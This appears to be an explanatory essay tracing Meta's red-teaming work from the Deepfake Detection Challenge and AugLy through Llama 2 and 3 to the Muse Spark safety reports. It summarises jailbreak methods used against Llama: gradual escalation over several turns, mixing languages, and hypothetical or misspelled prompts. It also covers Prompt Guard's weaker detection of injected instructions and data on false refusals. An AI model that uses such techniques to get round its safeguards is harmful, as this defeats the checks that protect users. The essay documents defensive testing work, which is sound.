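Researchers still use the DFDC, often to test detectors on data they were not trained on. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose two detectors because they had not been trained on the DFDC, and tested them on 70 of its clips. The better detector got 49% right, because it labeled 86% of the real videos fake. The 1,901 students who watched the same clips got 63% right.

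Psychologists also reuse the data from Groh and colleagues, including the predictions of Seferbekov's model, to study how people and AI can make decisions together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reported that the model was 78% accurate on 54 videos, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reported an AUC of 0.95. The data are convenient for such studies, but the model dates from 2020 and the face swaps from 2019, so the results don't show how well detectors work now.

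*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three freely available video detectors on newer material, which users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The whole collection, which included 45 hours of video, came from 88 websites in 52 languages. The best detector, GenConViT, had an average AUC of 0.96 on four older datasets, including the DFDC, but 0.63 on the new videos. The other two scored at or near 0.5 on the new videos. The paper reports an average fall of 50%, but the figures in its table give about 41%.

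Some of the failures came from assumptions that the DFDC shared. Most detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video contains a fake face, and that every face in it is fake. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 17% lower on videos manipulated somewhere other than the face. Two of the detectors were also 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and can produce a whole scene from scratch.

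Further training on part of the new collection raised GenConViT's accuracy to 75%, and the best commercial detector reached 78%. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained human analysts would be at least 90% accurate. Their videos were probably harder than average, since people mostly submit a video for checking when they can't tell whether it is real, but those are also the videos people would want a detector for.

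Later tests support this. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors on short, silent clips from newer generators. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 for people. The detectors dated from 2018 to 2023, so the result mainly shows how quickly a detector goes out of date.

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, ran a broader test, with 95 detectors and 200 people. On a recent benchmark of mostly well-lit, front-facing videos, the average detector got 61% right and the average person 74%. The researchers then had volunteers film themselves at home on their own devices, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and used publicly available tools to swap the faces. On these videos the detectors' average dropped to 54%,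 while people averaged 78%.

Postiglione and colleagues also pooled the judgments of people and detectors. On the benchmark, the combination reached 94%, better than either group alone. On the home videos it reached 92%, the same as people alone, though adding the detectors removed the few confident mistakes that remained. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos, which is the more troublesome error on a platform where fakes are rare.

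## From moderation filters to Llama, 2020–2026

WIRED reported in July 2020 that the red team had also tested Facebook's misinformation detectors and its classifiers for political ads, with a US election coming that November. Facebook does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell how well either performed.

### A library of disguises

On 17 June 2021, Facebook released AugLy, a free software library for altering audio, images, text and video. According to Facebook's *AugLy* (2021), many of its more than 100 augmentations imitated changes people had made to get content past the company's automatic systems. One makes a picture look like a screenshot of a social media post, and others lay text or emoji over a picture.

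Papakipos and Bitton (2022) compared their library, AugLy, with three popular ones for altering images. One of these, imgaug, offered 179 kinds of change to AugLy's 34, but none of the three could overlay text, emoji or a screenshot frame. The developers of those three mainly wanted to help people train models, while Papakipos and Bitton wanted to copy what users do online.

Facebook used AugLy to train SimSearchNet, a model that finds near-copies of known images. It also used the library to test entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and said these tests had influenced who finished in the top five. AugLy's public release came a year after the contest, so the organisers must have had an earlier, internal version. The claim about the winners is plausible, because most of the test clips had augmentations and the top two teams had almost the same score, but Facebook didn't publish a ranking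 without the augmentations.

Papakipos and Bitton also tested AugLy on three well-known image classifiers. They took 250 photos from each of two test sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and altered them enough for a person to notice the change but still recognise the subject. They measured how often the correct label was among a model's five best guesses before and after each change. Two older models, VGG16 and ResNet-152, lost accuracy on every type of change. The newer EfficientNet-L2 lost little accuracy on most of them, but more on blur and random noise.

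The models' training images probably explain this. VGG16 and ResNet-152 had trained on images altered in a few simple ways, such as cropping and mirroring. EfficientNet-L2 had trained on many more kinds of alteration, including black rectangles that hide part of the picture, much as an overlay does. None of the three had trained on blur or noise. The deepfake detectors' good results on blurred clips fit this explanation.

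Papakipos and Bitton concluded that retraining on altered data is an effective defence. Their experiment can't really establish that, because they compared three already trained models, which also differed in size and design, and retrained none of them.

### Matching copies

Two days after releasing AugLy, Facebook opened another contest, with $200,000 in prizes. Contestants received a million reference images and 50,000 queries, according to Facebook's *The Image Similarity Challenge and data set for detecting image manipulation* (2021). Some queries were altered copies of reference images, and contestants had to match each copy to its original.

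The images included still frames from the DFDC's original footage, without face swaps. Others came from Casual Conversations, with faces that researchers at the Technical University of Munich had modified. Facebook used AugLy to alter many of the queries and paid people to alter a smaller number by hand, for example by drawing on them.

Copy detection was a more modest task than deepfake detection, because it only requires recognising material already in a collection, rather than judging a video that nobody has checked. Once a fact-checker has identified a fake, a platform can use software to search for cropped or captioned copies, although this doesn't help with the first upload.

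### A new home, but the same targets

On 22 June 2021, Facebook (2021) published a statement on "Responsible AI", its name for work on the fairness, robustness and transparency of its AI, among other things. The company also had a Responsible AI team. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took charge of this work in 2018 and left in 2021. Canton began leading it in 2021, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

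Facebook listed the red team under "Robustness & Safety", along with AugLy and the DFDC. Two years after the red team was founded, its job was still to test the company's integrity systems. *Stefan Hermanek*, RSA Conference's profile of the team's product manager, describes the job the same way. Hermanek led the AI Red Table, an online event in May 2021 where red teamers from industry and academia compared methods.

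The statement covered work from across the company, so it doesn't prove that the red team reported to the Responsible AI team then. Canton's move from leading the red team to leading Responsible AI connects the two more clearly. It also put him in a position to work on the safety of Meta's language models when the company began releasing them.

### Red-teaming Llama 2

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta lets other people download and run. Meta released Llama 2, which included a version for conversation, in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that more than 350 people had taken part in red teaming the models. They were employees, contractors and staff of outside vendors, with expertise in subjects including cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and creative writing. Most of them joined for particular exercises, unlike the members of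 Facebook's original red team, which had been a standing group of specialists.

Participants received definitions of the risk categories and a handful of examples. Each joined a subteam that focused on one category, such as criminal planning or unqualified health advice, or on one style of attack, such as hypothetical or misspelled questions. After each conversation, the participant noted the kinds of risk and rated the degree of risk on a five-point scale. Meta used the conversations to train the next version of the model, and the red team tested it again.

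Touvron and colleagues measured progress by counting how many prompts per person per hour produced a response that broke the rules. They called this number the model's robustness, although lower is better. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, it fell over several rounds from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one successful attack per tester about every 33 minutes on average to one about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. A new version typically resisted about 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise.

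The 90% figure is less informative than the hourly rate because it covers only attacks that Meta already knew about. Facebook could have reported a similar success after retraining its nudity filter on dots. For the hourly rate, testers could change their approach, but the rate would also fall if they ran out of ideas. All of the testing covered answers in English, though some prompts were in other languages.

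The testing did affect what Meta released. The company held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to red-team it.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues measured this with 210 prompts that looked dangerous but weren't, including one for a recipe called "Christmas Crack". The model refused these prompts more often as they added safety data to its training. False refusals of ordinary requests remained rare, at about 0.05%. In Forbes' *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Red Team Hackers*, Canton said that a model that refuses everything is "super safe but it's useless". Moderators face the same problem when a filter removes acceptable posts.

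### What changed by Llama 3

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) describes a red team of experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and integrity, along with language specialists who knew the integrity problems of particular countries. Moderation experience was therefore one of several recognised parts of the work.

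The new models could handle longer documents, more languages and tools such as web search. The red team tested these abilities separately and then together. They also used software to automate attacks over several turns of a conversation. Longer conversations generally led to more harmful answers, partly because a tester could start with a harmless request and escalate gradually.

The Llama testers also found that mixing languages in one conversation could easily produce more harmful answers. Facebook employees had discovered much the same weakness in the company's hate-speech filters at the 2018 risk-a-thon. The Llama testers may have thought of this independently, since mixing languages is a natural test for any system whose safety training is mostly in one language at a time.

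Meta also released separate filters with the model. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that checks requests and answers for 13 categories of harm, plus misuse of code tools. In English, checking both requests and answers cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Another filter, Prompt Guard, checks for attempts to override a model's instructions. In tests it caught 97.5% of direct attempts that differed from its training data, but only 71.4% of instructions hidden in outside material. Like the model Facebook had placed in front of its nudity classifier, these filters add a second system so that the first doesn't have to resist every attack.

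Some tests measured what a person could do with the model's help, so they had no real equivalent in moderation. In one, 62 employees attempted simulated cyberattacks, first with only the internet and then with Llama 3 as well. In another, two-person teams spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and only some teams could use the model. Neither study found that Llama 3 gave people a significant advantage.

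The red-teaming part of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the number of testers or an hourly rate of successful attacks. Meta's safety benchmarks were internal, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders couldn't reproduce the results. Readers therefore can't tell from the two papers whether Llama 3 was harder to break than Llama 2.

### Answer keys and judgments

Each video in the DFDC was labeled real or fake, so a computer could give each team a single score. A chatbot's answer has no such label until someone decides what counts as harmful and judges the answer by that standard.

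For one evaluation of Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation of Meta's rules if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. The raters agreed closely on Llama 2's answers, but less closely on those from models that broke the rules more often. Touvron and colleagues warned that the rules, which Meta had written, were likely to favour its own model.

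A chatbot tester can also change their messages after each answer, which is closer to what the Instagram users had done than the contest's fixed disguises were. The contest's advantage was that Facebook released a dataset other researchers could use to repeat much of the test.

### Who moved from deepfakes to Llama

The main paper on the DFDC dataset had seven authors. The table compares their names with the published credits for three Llama releases, including Code Llama, a version for programming introduced by Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023).

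| DFDC author | Llama 2 | Code Llama | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristian Canton Ferrer | Author and red team organiser | Author | Core contributor |
| Joanna Bitton | Red team organiser | Author | Core contributor |
| Russ Howes | Not listed | Not listed | Contributor |
| Brian Dolhansky | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ben Pflaum | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Jikuo Lu | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
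| Menglin Wang | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Core contributors to Llama 3 worked on it for at least two thirds of the project, and contributors for at least a fifth. The list does not include Howes's role, so he may not have worked on safety. The record of the other four ends with the DFDC. They may have left Meta, moved to other work there or helped without a credit. Zoë Papakipos, who wrote the AugLy paper with Bitton, was also a core contributor to Llama 3.

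Bitton is the clearest link between the two kinds of work. She and Aaron Grattafiori joined Pavlova and Evtimov (2024) at the hacker conference DEF CON to give *Taming the Beast*, a talk on how Meta had red-teamed Llama 3. According to the conference programme, Bitton was an original member of Facebook's AI red team and led automation, safety and red teaming on many internal projects. The programme also describes AugLy as a way to "bypass classifiers", which is blunter than Facebook's own announcement.

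The other three speakers had different backgrounds. Grattafiori, a lead for AI red teaming, had led Meta's cybersecurity red team for more than six years, simulating insider threats, ransomware and other attacks. Ivan Evtimov had studied adversarial machine learning at the University of Washington and was the technical lead for red teaming Code Llama and Llama 3. Maya Pavlova had built systems for testing AI fairness before she began automating attacks.

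The 21 people whom Touvron and colleagues thanked for organising the Llama 2 red team were a similar mixture. They included Canton, Bitton, Evtimov and Grattafiori, but no other author of the DFDC paper. The DEF CON programme advertised a discussion of which lessons from decades of security work applied to AI, but did not mention deepfakes or the contest.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

In November 2023, four months after the release of Llama 2, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* reported that most members went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reported that Meta had laid off some of the team earlier that year.

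Meta split up its Responsible AI team later in the same month as the UK AI Safety Summit, although its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* had said that the company continued to invest in the team. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said that former members would still support responsible AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

Canton and Bitton had worked on Llama 2 before the break-up, so the move to generative AI was already under way. The break-up brought the company's structure closer to the work people were doing. By August 2024, Bitton, Evtimov and Pavlova all belonged to a trust and safety group within generative AI. In an undated job advertisement, *AI Research Scientist, Generative AI Red Teaming*, Meta sought recruits for its "Generative AI Red Team". It preferred applicants with a background in adversarial machine learning and generative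 AI, and did not ask for experience in content moderation.

### Testing at Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta reorganised again in May 2025, dividing a single large AI organisation into smaller teams, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). In June, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced that Canton would become its associate director.

A newer division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), now develops the company's main models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first on 8 April 2026. That month, Meta also promised to publish safety reports explaining its test results, its release decisions and the weaknesses it was still trying to fix.

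Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) credits the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team". The same groups wrote the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) in June and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. The reports name Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li as contacts. Neither co-wrote the DFDC paper or is listed as a contributor to Llama 3, but because the reports credit groups, they don't show whether any of the earlier red teamers still do this work.

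The tests have moved further from content moderation. Before Meta added safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold of the company's safety framework in some areas, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk. For the original Muse Spark, the testers also used PropensityBench, developed by researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI. The university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* says PropensityBench puts a model through complex, high-stakes scenarios.

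Meta's newer products take actions for their users as well as answering them. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explained the safety design of the company's Muse agent, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on protections for a later set of models. Tarek Sheasha was a core contributor to Llama 3, so some experience from Llama reached the new division, though he was not an author of the DFDC paper.
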